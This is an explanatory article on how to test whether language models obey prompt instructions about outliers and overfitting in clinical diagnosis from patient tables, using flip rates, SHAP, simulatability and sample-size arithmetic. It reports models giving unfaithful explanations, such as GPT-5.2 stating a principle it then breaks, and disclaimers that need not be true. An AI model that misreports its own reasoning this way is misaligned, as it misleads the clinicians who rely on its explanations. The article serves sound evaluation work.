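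Both explanations also cover nearly every column in the record. A model that imitates them will mention haemoglobin whether or not it used the value, so the mention doesn't show how much haemoglobin affected the diagnosis.

### What the doctors rated

Shao and colleagues measured the quality of explanations on four scales from 1 to 10: how easily a doctor can understand the explanation, how logical it is, how well it agrees with medical knowledge, and whether it covers the evidence on both sides. Three doctors scored 100 explanations from each of five methods. The language model Qwen3-30B scored the other methods, using a prompt that had reached 90% agreement with the doctors. Qwen3-30B was also one of those other methods, so it apparently scored its own explanations.

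None of the scales covers whether the explanation reports what determined the prediction. The highest band for balance calls for a brief discussion of why the opposing evidence doesn't change the conclusion, and a sentence dismissing an outlier fits this well whether or not it is true.

One sample explanation concerns a 74-year-old with lung cancer whose granulocyte-to-lymphocyte ratio is 1.82. It describes this ratio as borderline because "some studies" link values above 1.8 to inflammation. Elsewhere, Shao and colleagues give 0.86 to 2.63 as the typical range for patients in this table who had no clots. The 1.8 cut-off is just below the patient's own value, so it looks chosen to suit the conclusion, yet the explanation scored 7 out of 10 for medical support.

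The scales also fail to distinguish a model's explanation of its own predictions from one written by another model. Lasso, a conventional statistical method, produces no written explanations, so Qwen3-235B wrote them from Lasso's predictions and coefficients. On the diabetes table, these explanations scored 8.39 for logic, against 8.38 for those from RCA with GPT-4.1. Because the coefficients determine Lasso's predictions, the explanations Qwen3-235B wrote may well be more faithful than RCA's.

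On a version of the thrombosis table into which Shao and colleagues had introduced outliers, Qwen3-235B with statistical tools diagnosed 19% of the test patients correctly and RCA with GPT-4.1 diagnosed 83%, but their explanation scores differed by at most 0.16 points on any scale. Shao and colleagues report no direct correlation between predictive performance and explanation scores in their tests with degraded data. They add that modern models write good explanatory text whether or not the prediction is right. This fits poorly with their main argument that accuracy and good explanations both come from a deep understanding of the data. However, explanation scores did fall along with accuracy when they removed parts of RCA.

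Clinicians also compared 50 pairs of explanations from RCA and Qwen3-235B for each table, and preferred RCA's in 72% to 89% of comparisons, depending on the table and the scale. (The number of clinicians is given as three in the method description and five in the results table. The percentages fit three, who would make 150 judgements per table.) This is good evidence that clinicians like RCA's explanations. But when the two systems gave different diagnoses, the clinicians may have been choosing the more sensible diagnosis rather than the better explanation.

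Doctors were the right choice for judging plausibility. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that technical language may convince a layperson when a doctor would notice the flawed reasoning. They also cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its prediction was wrong.

### Comparing a stated rule with the predictions

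A test of faithfulness has to compare the explanation with what the model does. Garnelo and Czarnecki came close to this with 20 artificial tasks in which each point had two coordinates and the classes formed shapes such as crescents, rings or a checkerboard. Claude Opus 4.6 received 160 labelled points per task and labelled 40 new ones. In the same reply, it explained its rule in words and wrote it as a line of code, and the researchers used the code to draw the boundary between the classes.

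In 6 tasks, both the predictions and the explanation matched the true pattern. In 4, the predictions largely matched it but the explanation did not. In the other 10, neither did. The explanation did not match the true pattern in 14 of the 20 tasks, even though the tables had two columns, the number with which the model predicts best.

The researchers judged the explanations against the true pattern, not the model's own predictions, so the 14 incorrect explanations were not necessarily unfaithful. Where the explanation and the predictions were both wrong, the model may have accurately described the mistaken rule it used. The 4 mixed tasks are better evidence of unfaithfulness, because a wrong rule is unlikely to have produced predictions that matched the true pattern.

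Even in the 6 successes, Claude may have copied the labels of nearby points, as its other predictions with two columns suggest, and then described the shape that the answers formed. "Points inside the ring belong to class 1" would then summarize its answers accurately without describing how it reached them.

A more direct check would be to run the model's code on the 40 new points and count how often its output matches the model's own labels. A clinical team could likewise ask for the diagnostic rule as code and run it on the patient table. If the code never uses haemoglobin but its output often differs from the model's diagnoses, something outside the code is affecting those diagnoses, possibly haemoglobin.

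Such disagreements would not be surprising in RCA, because the prediction prompt lets the model refer to the rules but includes the instruction "don't limit yourself to them". Outliers could therefore have affected the diagnoses even if the rule base shows no trace of them.

### Comparing stated influence with measured influence

Researchers can also measure how much each feature affects a prediction and compare the result with the model's explanation. A common measurement tool is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP adds the patient's features one at a time, in different orders, and averages how much each one changes the prediction.

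Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of a clot with no data about a patient. It predicts 20% from the platelet count alone, 30% from the D-dimer alone, and 50% from both. The platelet count adds 10 points when it comes first and 20 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 15 points. D-dimer adds 20 or 30 points, so its SHAP value is 25. The two values add up to 40 points, the whole rise from 10% to 50%. A real table has too many possible orders to try them all, so the software samples a few. It fills in the features that have not yet been added with values from typical records.

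*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) applied SHAP to four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Without solved examples, the models estimated probabilities for three financial tables, on bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring professional licences. For each numeric feature, the researchers correlated its values with its SHAP values across 250 rows. They classed the feature's influence as positive if the correlation was above 0.1, negative if below −0.1 and neutral otherwise. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to predict whether the influence would be positive, negative or neutral.

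The models' answers agreed with SHAP for 25% to 57% of features on average, depending on the model and on whether the prompt also asked for a short rationale. Choosing at random among three answers would give 33%. Gemma-2-9B did best and was clearly better than random guessing, matching 27 of 47 features when it gave rationales. Qwen-2.5-7B matched 14. On the bankruptcy table, Qwen and Mistral each predicted that their most influential feature would have a positive effect, but SHAP showed a strongly negative one. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the answers reflected words in the feature names, such as "profit", rather than how the models used the numbers.

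This is weaker evidence about explanations like RCA's than it first appears. The models were given only a feature's name, with no record or prediction to explain, so the study tests whether they can describe how they generally use that feature. A model could misdescribe how it usually uses platelet counts and still correctly report that it ignored a count of 2300 in one patient. The correlations can also depend on a few extreme values. One bankruptcy feature ranges from about −12 to 4,117 even after excluding the lowest and highest 1% of companies.

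A SHAP value for a single patient would be more useful. If the model ignores a haemoglobin of 1350, the SHAP value for haemoglobin should be close to zero. But a SHAP value close to zero doesn't prove that the model ignored the haemoglobin, which could raise the risk in some combinations with other features and lower it in others, so that the effects cancel out. With the settings that AlMarri and colleagues used, explaining 63 patients with 17 features each would also take about 22,700 calls to the model. Changing the suspicious number and asking again takes far fewer.

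### Does an explanation help predict the next answer?

Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested faithfulness by planting a hidden cue that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then checking whether its explanation mentions the cue. In a clinical prompt, the cue might be a note that a colleague suspects a clot. At least two studies from 2025 used this older approach on newer models, including reasoning models. But leaving out the cue is unfaithful only if the cue affected the answer, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such tests are losing their value because the cues influence newer models less often.

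This is less of a problem when the cue is an outlier. If a haemoglobin of 1350 does not change the model's diagnosis, the team has learnt what it wanted to know, even if it has learnt nothing about the explanations.

Mayne and colleagues propose a different test, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do with similar patients. One model diagnoses a patient and explains why. A second model then guesses how the first will diagnose a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The *normalised simulatability gain* is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

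gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if explanations raise the second model's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 33%.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, three of them clinical (heart disease, Pima diabetes and breast cancer recurrence). In most datasets, including the clinical ones, both cases in a pair were real rows that differed in at most two features. Averaged over five guessing models, the gain was between 11.0% and 36.5%, depending on which model wrote the explanations. By dataset, the gain was highest on Pima diabetes, at 42.8%, and lowest on a set of moral dilemmas, at 6.0%. These explanations therefore contained information about how the models would behave, at least on average.

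Most of that information did not require self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. In all five families, the replacement explanations gave 88% to 95% of the gain from the models' own. Another model can work out that high glucose probably led to a diagnosis of diabetes. The small remaining advantage suggests that models have some information about their own decisions, contrary to the view of Herrewijnen and colleagues that models have no access to the processes behind them.

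The failures matter more for judging whether a model followed its instructions. In about 5% to 15% of cases, all five guessing models were wrong after reading the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

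Anyone reading only the first answer would have believed in the principle. "Outlier values should not decide the diagnosis" is the same kind of principle, because it implies how the model would answer if the values were different. The explanation for a single patient can't show whether the model would answer that way.

It is also hard to predict which features a model will misdescribe. On the breast cancer table, misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. A difference in the degree of malignancy, the most influential feature, had almost no effect on how often explanations were misleading.

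None of this tests outliers directly. Mayne and colleagues converted numbers into categories such as "normal cholesterol", so no model had to handle an impossible value. They also stress that the gain is an average, which may not be enough assurance where safety depends on the worst cases.

### Is changing the input a fair test?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that many common tests of faithfulness are poorly suited to language models. These tests change or delete part of the input and check whether the prediction changes. But a model can give different answers to the same input, and even a missing comma can change its answer. It may also ignore the input and answer from what it learnt in training. Altered text may look unnatural and cause behaviour that the original would not, such as a refusal.

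Controls can account for randomness and sensitivity to wording. Repeating the unchanged record shows how often the diagnosis changes without any edit. Making a harmless edit, such as changing a haemoglobin of 135 to 136, shows how often any edit changes it. Mayne and colleagues estimated that, in their own test, inconsistency in the models' answers limited the possible gain to 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The measured gains were about 35% for both, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

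A model that ignores the record and gives every patient the more common diagnosis will appear to follow the instruction, because correcting the haemoglobin value doesn't change its answer. The team can detect this by also changing a value that should affect the diagnosis, such as raising the D-dimer sharply, and checking whether the answer changes.

The tests also tend to assume that each part of the input contributes independently, which can be misleading for the patient with two outliers. Suppose the model predicts "no thrombosis" whenever any value looks impossible. Repairing only the haemoglobin leaves a platelet count of 2300, and repairing only the platelet count leaves a haemoglobin of 1350, so the prediction stays the same in both cases. Someone who repaired one value at a time would conclude that neither outlier affected the diagnosis, although together they determined it. The team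 therefore also needs to repair both at once.

Unnatural text is less of a concern here because the strange number is already in the record, and repairing it makes the record look more ordinary.

Changing the input can show which values affected a model's answer but not how, so the objection is strongest against claims about the model's whole decision process. This kind of test is nearly enough to check whether a model followed "do not rely on outliers", because that instruction is about which values affect the answer. It is much less useful for "do not overfit", which doesn't identify a value to change.

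### How much a disclaimer is worth

A sentence such as "I set this value aside" still counts for something. How much depends on how often a model writes it after using the value. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model ignored an outlier, and that it writes the disclaimer 90% of the time when it did. If it also writes one 70% of the time when it used the outlier, perhaps because the prompt mentions outliers, the disclaimer raises the chance that it complied only to

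(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 56%.

If the model writes false disclaimers only 10% of the time, the chance rises to 90%. Nobody can learn this rate from the explanations alone, so the team has to change the values and count how often the diagnosis changes despite a disclaimer.

An explanation breaks the instruction if it gives the outlier as a reason for the diagnosis. This doesn't prove that the outlier was decisive, because the model may have reached the same diagnosis without it. But searching a few hundred explanations for such sentences is an easy way to find cases worth testing. If an explanation doesn't mention the outlier, the model may have ignored it, missed it or used it.

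Flagging a value is useful even if the explanation is unfaithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest judging explanations partly by whether they help people act, but warn that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. The advice to verify a haemoglobin of 1350 is an exception, because a nurse can check it against the laboratory's report without knowing what determined the diagnosis. If the report gives 135, the team can correct the record and run the model again.

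## How can compliance be measured on a few hundred patients?

A small team can also test compliance by replacing each patient's true haemoglobin with an impossible value and running the model again. The *flip rate* is the share of patients whose diagnosis changes. If the instruction works, the flip rate should be lower with it than without it.

Shao and colleagues removed whole components of RCA in their experiments but never just the sentences about outliers, so they did not run this comparison.

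Counting flips doesn't require knowing who has the disease, so the team can use every patient in the table except the few who appear as solved examples in the prompt. It also matters much less that only 32 of the 315 patients in the thrombosis table have clots.

Flips also show changes that don't appear in average scores. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compares models for deep vein thrombosis and finds that models with similar overall performance can give very different predictions for the same person. Two prompts could likewise have the same accuracy but disagree about many patients.

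### Four versions of each patient

The basic design varies whether the instruction is present and whether the value is clean or corrupted. Adding two more versions of each record makes the results much easier to interpret.

| Version of the record | Example | What a compliant model does |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Haemoglobin 135 | Gives the same diagnosis as without the instruction |
| Corrupted | Haemoglobin 1350 | Gives the same diagnosis as when the value is missing |
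| Repaired by code | Haemoglobin "not available" | Decides on the other features |
| True extreme | D-dimer raised from 0.8 to 6 | Changes its diagnosis if a clinician would |

The corrupted value has to be impossible, not just high. If someone types a D-dimer of 0.89 as 8.9, nobody can tell from the record that it is wrong, and a good model should use it. A unit error works better. Some laboratories report D-dimer in milligrams per litre and others in micrograms, so 0.89 could enter the table as 890, which makes a clot look more likely. The opposite mistake turns 4.2 into 0.0042 and makes a clot look less likely. The team needs both kinds of error, and should assign one to each patient at random before the first run and keep it the same under every prompt.

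The repaired record, in which a range check has replaced the outlier with "not available", is a fairer comparison than the clean one. A model that disregards a haemoglobin of 1350 cannot recover the true value of 135, so if haemoglobin mattered for that patient, the model may give a different diagnosis from the one it gave for the clean record even if it follows the instruction perfectly. If the diagnoses for the corrupted and repaired records agree, the model has probably ignored the value. If they differ mostly in the direction opposite to the error, the model is avoiding whatever the outlier suggests, as the attention heads did in the experiment by Hong and colleagues. The repaired record also shows whether the written instruction works any better than the range check, which takes one line of code.

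Test cases with true extreme values show whether a model ignores everything unusual. Suitable cases can come from RCA's final rules for the thrombosis table, which require three moderate risk factors to predict a clot when D-dimer is below 1.0, but only one when it is 2.0 or more. For a patient with two such factors, raising the D-dimer from 0.8 to 6 should therefore change the prediction from "no clot" to "clot".

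A clinician should approve each altered record. Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method of editing records to breast cancer data and found that it produced medically inconsistent patients. Using patients whose D-dimer really is very high avoids part of this problem, because the extreme record is genuine and the team only has to invent the ordinary one.

### Three prompts

Because any added sentence can change some diagnoses, the team runs each record with no added sentence, with the instruction, and with a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place. For example:

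- Instruction: "Do not rely on outlying values when you make the diagnosis."
- Neutral sentence: "Each record describes one patient who had a catheter in place."

The neutral sentence is true of every patient in the table and gives no advice. The main comparison is between the prompt with this sentence and the prompt with the instruction. Comparing the neutral prompt with one that has no added sentence shows how much of the change comes from adding words alone.

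Everything else stays fixed, including the percentiles, the solved examples and the output format. Each record goes into a new conversation so that it can't influence the diagnosis of the next patient. Four versions, three prompts and five runs of each combination for 315 patients come to 18,900 calls to the model. A team with less money could drop the prompt with no added sentence, which would cut the number of calls by a third.

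### How often the diagnosis changes by itself

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it picks each piece of text at random from a set of likely ones, as *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* points out. Setting the temperature (the degree of randomness) to zero reduces this variation, but answers from models that run on a company's servers may still vary.

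If a model answers "clot" in a share q of its runs on an unchanged record, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 18% for q = 0.1. A flip rate of 18% or 19% between clean and corrupted records could then be due entirely to run-to-run variation rather than the haemoglobin value.

The team needs to measure this noise on the clean records separately for each prompt, because an instruction might make the model more consistent in general. That would lower the flip rate even if outliers influenced the model as much as before.

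Taking the majority answer of five runs removes most of the noise. In the example, two majorities obtained this way would disagree less than 2% of the time. The method works less well for patients on whom the model's answers are evenly split, but there are usually fewer of them.

### Comparing the two flip rates

Suppose a team tests 63 patients and uses the majority answer for each. Corrupting the haemoglobin value flips the answer for 12 patients with the neutral sentence and 7 with the instruction. This drop in the flip rate from 19% to 11% looks like a success. The table compares the same patients' results under both prompts.

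| | Flips with the instruction | Stable with the instruction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips without it | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Stable without it | 3 | 48 | 51 |
| Total | 7 | 56 | 63 |

McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two yes/no results for the same patients. Silvestri and colleagues used it to compare a model with a guessing method on the same multiple-choice questions. The test excludes the 52 patients who behaved the same way under both prompts, because they carry no information about the difference between the prompts. Of the remaining 11 patients, 8 flipped only without the instruction and 3 only with it.

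If the instruction had no effect, each of these 11 would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates the chance that 11 tosses split at least as unevenly as 8 to 3, in either direction. Of the 2,048 possible sequences of 11 tosses, 232 contain at most three heads, so

p = 2 × 232 / 2,048 ≈ 0.23.

A difference this large would occur by chance almost one time in four. The doubling allows for the possibility that the instruction makes things worse, which a team should not rule out if naming outliers can draw attention to them.

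With the same proportions in 315 patients, 40 would flip only without the instruction and 15 only with it, and p would be about 0.001. The estimated drop in the flip rate is 8 percentage points with either 63 or 315 patients, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 18 points with 63 patients and from 3 to 12 with 315.

A p-value of 0.23 therefore doesn't show that the instruction failed. If these proportions were true, an experiment with 63 patients would give a p-value below 0.05 only about a quarter of the time, and one with 315 patients about nine times in ten. If fewer than six patients flip under just one of the two prompts, the p-value can't fall below 0.05, so the instruction's effect can't be tested on a model that hardly ever flips. It is then sensible to conclude that the model didn't need the instruction for this kind of error.

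Running each of 63 patients five times produces 315 comparisons, but the five runs of one patient mostly repeat the same information. A team that enters all 315 into McNemar's test as if they came from separate patients could get a p-value of 0.001 when the evidence supports only 0.23.

### A lower flip rate can mean fewer diagnoses of disease

A model that merely becomes more reluctant to diagnose a clot will flip its diagnosis less often, as will a model that gives everyone the more common diagnosis. The more reluctant model's accuracy will probably rise too, so the change looks like compliance.

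An instruction can stop a diagnosis from flipping without reducing the outlier's influence, which is easiest to see if the team asks for a risk as well as a diagnosis. Suppose the model diagnoses a clot when the risk is above 50%. Without the instruction, it puts the risk at 20% for the clean record and 60% for the corrupted one, so the diagnosis flips. With the instruction, both risks are lower, at 5.3% and 25%, so the diagnosis stays at "no clot". But the outlier multiplies the odds by six in both cases, from 1:4 to 3:2 without the instruction and from 1:18 to 1:3 with it. Stated risks may not match how the model decides, so they supplement the flip counts and don't replace them.

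The published results for RCA show why a team should report all four cells of the confusion matrix. Shao and colleagues give the accuracy, F1 and MCC of several versions of the system on the thrombosis test set of 63 patients. These figures are consistent only if four of the patients had clots, so readers can calculate the cells from them.

| Version of RCA | Clots found (of 4) | False alarms (of 59) | Accuracy |
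|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, complete | 1 | 5 | 87.3% |
| GPT-4.1, without the rules check | 1 | 10 | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, complete | 2 | 12 | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, without the rules check | 3 | 24 | 60.3% |

The prompt for the rules check forbids rules that are based on outliers or are too specific. The check's effect on accuracy is weak evidence that the model followed these instructions, because the complete system is more accurate only through raising fewer false alarms. With the check, GPT-4.1 found no more clots and Qwen2.5-72B found one fewer. These counts are what one would expect if the check made the system more reluctant to predict a clot, though only four patients had clots, which is far too few to settle it. A program that always answers "no clot" would be right for 59 of the 63 patients (93.7%), which is better than either model achieved with or without the check.

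For each prompt, the team should report the four cells, the majority-class baseline and the *sensitivity*, which is the share of patients with the disease whom the model finds. It should calculate these on the clean records first. An instruction about outliers should change little on those records, so if it halves the number of predicted clots, the model has shifted towards "no disease" and the lower flip rate is weak evidence about how it handles outliers.

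The true extremes provide a second check. Suppose raising the D-dimer changes the diagnosis of 30 patients with the neutral sentence. If it changes 29 with the instruction, the model still responds to real evidence. If it changes only 14, the model fails the test, even if a mistyped haemoglobin changes very few diagnoses.

### When the outlier is in the examples

RCA's rule-writing prompt includes the words "don't let your rules be destroyed by outliers easily". The danger here is an outlier among the patients the model learns from, even if the patient it later diagnoses has ordinary values.

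To test this, the team corrupts a value in one labelled patient's data, has the model write its rules again, and counts how many other patients' diagnoses change. It compares this count with the number that change when the model writes its rules again from the uncorrupted data, which can be large because the rules differ each time.

One set of rules determines every diagnosis, so a chance change to a single rule can change fifty diagnoses at once. McNemar's test would count them as fifty separate pieces of evidence. The team should instead repeat the procedure with, say, 20 different groups of labelled patients and compare the results group by group. If the instruction reduces the number of changed diagnoses in 15 of the 20 groups and increases it in 5, the same coin-toss calculation gives a p-value of about 0.04. This still overstates the evidence somewhat, because groups drawn from one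 small table share many patients.

### Four tests for overfitting

The team can test "do not overfit" using the definition of overfitting. The team has the model write rules from 20 labelled patients, 10 with clots and 10 without, once with the instruction and once with the neutral sentence. It then applies both sets of rules to those 20 patients, with their diagnoses removed, and to patients the model has never seen. The instruction should raise the score on the new patients.

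The gap between the two scores can shrink without any improvement in accuracy on new patients. Suppose that without the instruction, the rules get 90% of the old patients right and 75% of the new ones. With the instruction, they get 80% and 75%. The gap has shrunk from 15 points to 5, but only because the rules now do worse on the old patients.

A more pointed test is to plant a feature that predicts the diagnosis only in the labelled patients. The team could add a column for the rack that held the blood sample, A or B, and pair rack A with clots among the labelled patients while assigning racks at random to everyone else. It would then swap A and B in the records of new patients and count how often the model's diagnosis changes. The team also needs a control in which the labelled patients' racks are random too, to show how often the swap changes the diagnosis when the rack doesn't predict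 clots.

The feature should have no medical meaning. Blood group would be a poor choice because people with group O have fewer clots. The match also shouldn't be perfect. If the rack agreed with the diagnosis in all 20 patients, coincidence would be a bad explanation, and a model would have good statistical grounds for using the column. A match in 15 of 20 is a fairer test. In the earlier example with 11 irrelevant yes/no features, the chance that at least one matches or reverses the diagnosis in 15 or more of 20 patients is about 37%, so a cautious model should distrust such a match.

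The team can also shuffle the labels by randomly reassigning the 20 diagnoses among the 20 patients, so that any link between the features and the disease is accidental. The prompt should allow the answer "no reliable rule", and the team counts how often the model gives that answer and how many confident rules it writes instead. The team should define "confident" in advance, perhaps as any rule that predicts a diagnosis without a warning that the evidence is weak.

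A model given shuffled labels may still write "a high D-dimer means a clot". This rule is medically sound and the model probably learnt it from textbooks, so it isn't evidence of overfitting to these patients. Replacing the column names with codes such as F1 and F2 removes most of this knowledge, so any rule about F7 must come from the 20 patients. The team should also run the real labels with coded column names. An instruction is useful if it makes the model write fewer rules from shuffled labels but about as many as before from real ones. If it reduces both equally, it has only made the model less likely to write rules at all.

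The simplest test is to count how many new patients each rule covers and how many of those it gets right. This measures compliance almost directly even for "keep the rules general". But the count needs a comparison between patients with and without the condition. In Shao and colleagues' example of how RCA generalizes, the system replaced the narrow rule about one patient's white cells with a broader one: a granulocyte-to-lymphocyte ratio between 0.86 and 2.63 and a D-dimer below 1.12 make a clot less likely. Both limits come from patients without clots, three quarters of whom have a D-dimer of 1.12 or less. The new rule must cover many more people, but the example doesn't give the number of patients *with* clots who also fit it.

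About one patient in ten has a clot, so the broad rule is informative only if clearly fewer than ten of every 100 patients it covers have clots.

### How many patients are enough

A few hundred patients can be enough for the flip test, which compares two prompts on the same people. Estimating how well a prompt diagnoses takes far more patients. Current guidance on sample size comes from research on clinical prediction models, which are usually statistical formulas, but the same arithmetic applies to language models.

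Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, discuss the rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each to draw a curve comparing predicted with observed risks. They accept this only as a starting point, because the right number depends on the model and the setting. For a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate, they calculate that the study needs 949 patients, of whom 408 deteriorate. At the rate in the thrombosis table, a study would need about 980 patients to include even 100 with clots.

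Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, add formulas for yes/no predictions. For sensitivity, the number of patients needed is

N = s(1 − s) / (SE² × φ),

where s is the sensitivity the team expects, φ is the share of patients with the disease, and SE is the standard error the team will accept, equal to the width of the 95% confidence interval divided by 3.92. Whittle and colleagues suggest an interval no wider than 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the model finds half the clots and 32 patients in 315 have one, N is about 3,780. Doubling the acceptable width divides this by four, to about 945.

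A team with a fixed table can't choose N, and Riley and colleagues recommend that it calculate the expected precision before it starts. With all 32 clots in the test and half of them found, the interval for sensitivity runs from about 33% to 67%. With RCA's test set, where the version using GPT-4.1 found one clot out of four, an exact interval runs from under 1% to about 81%. No difference in sensitivity between two prompts could be convincing with so few cases. (The usual approximation breaks down for such small counts, as Whittle and colleagues warn, so the team should use an exact method.)

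A sample of 315 patients seems large enough to show whether an instruction changes how the model responds to a corrupted value, and to reveal a large loss of sensitivity, but too small to rule out a moderate one. A team would need data from other hospitals before using the prompt on real patients.

### Many prompts, old tables and new models

Most teams try several wordings before they settle on one. If a team tests 20 useless instructions and each has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, the chance that at least one appears to work is about 64%. This figure assumes independent tests, and tests on the same patients aren't quite independent. The team should choose its wording on one group of patients and test it once on another. If it has too few patients to split, it can divide the 0.05 threshold by the number of wordings it tried. For 20 wordings, the threshold would be 0.0025. The result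 for 315 patients in the worked example still meets that threshold.

The true extremes also help expose a model that has memorised the table, since it will repeat the recorded diagnosis for them too. Using a private table still protects better against memorisation.

Commercial models also change without much notice. If the team runs the neutral sentence on Monday and the instruction on Friday, an update on Wednesday could account for the whole difference in results. Running all the prompts in random order over the same days prevents this. The team should request a fixed version where the company offers one, as Shao and colleagues did with the version of GPT-4.1 dated 14 April 2025. Repeating a few dozen clean records at the end will show whether the model has changed anyway.

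Readers can judge most of these threats only if the team reports the details. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, provide a checklist of 19 main items and 50 sub-items, some of which apply only to certain kinds of study. The ones that matter most here ask for:

- the model's name, version and last training date, and for closed models the dates on which the team ran it;
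- the settings, such as the temperature and the random seed, and how consistent the outputs were;
- how the team designed and selected its prompts, and which data it used to do so;
- the number of patients and of outcome events in each analysis;
- how the team handled missing and imbalanced data;
- performance on measures the team specified in advance.

Under the checklist, researchers need a study protocol only when they evaluate a model as part of clinical work. A compliance test on old records is exempt, but the team should still write a dated page that specifies the wording, the corruptions and the main comparison in advance. This takes an hour and is the best answer to the suspicion that the team tried 20 prompts. The team should also report how many prompts it tried and rejected, although the checklist doesn't explicitly require this.

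*Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the checklist to 23 studies of kidney medicine and found that they often left out details of the prompts. When a study depends on a single sentence in a prompt, nobody can repeat it without the exact text.

### Which test fits which instruction

In every row of the table, "less" and "more" mean compared with the neutral sentence.

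| Instruction | Test | Passing result | Commonest false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not rely on outliers" | Corrupt a value in the patient's record and count flips | Fewer flips, while true extremes still change the diagnosis | The model predicts "no disease" more often |
| "Use the other features for patients with outliers" | Compare the corrupted record with one where the value is "not available" | The two diagnoses agree more often, whichever way the error points | The model leans away from whatever the outlier suggests, which is usually right when disease is rare |
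| "Don't let outliers affect the rules" | Corrupt one labelled patient and have the model rewrite its rules | Fewer diagnoses of other patients change, in most groups of labelled patients | The model ignores the labelled patients and writes textbook rules |
| "Do not overfit" | Compare scores on old and new patients, and plant a feature that predicts the diagnosis only in the old ones | A higher score on new patients, and fewer flips when the planted feature changes | The gap narrows because the score on old patients falls |
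| "Write only rules that the data support" | Shuffle the labels and code the column names | Fewer confident rules from shuffled labels, but about as many from real ones | The model writes fewer rules whatever the labels |
| "Keep the rules general" | Count the new patients each rule covers and how many it gets right | Rules cover more patients and still beat the majority-class baseline among them | A rule predicts "no disease" for nearly everyone |
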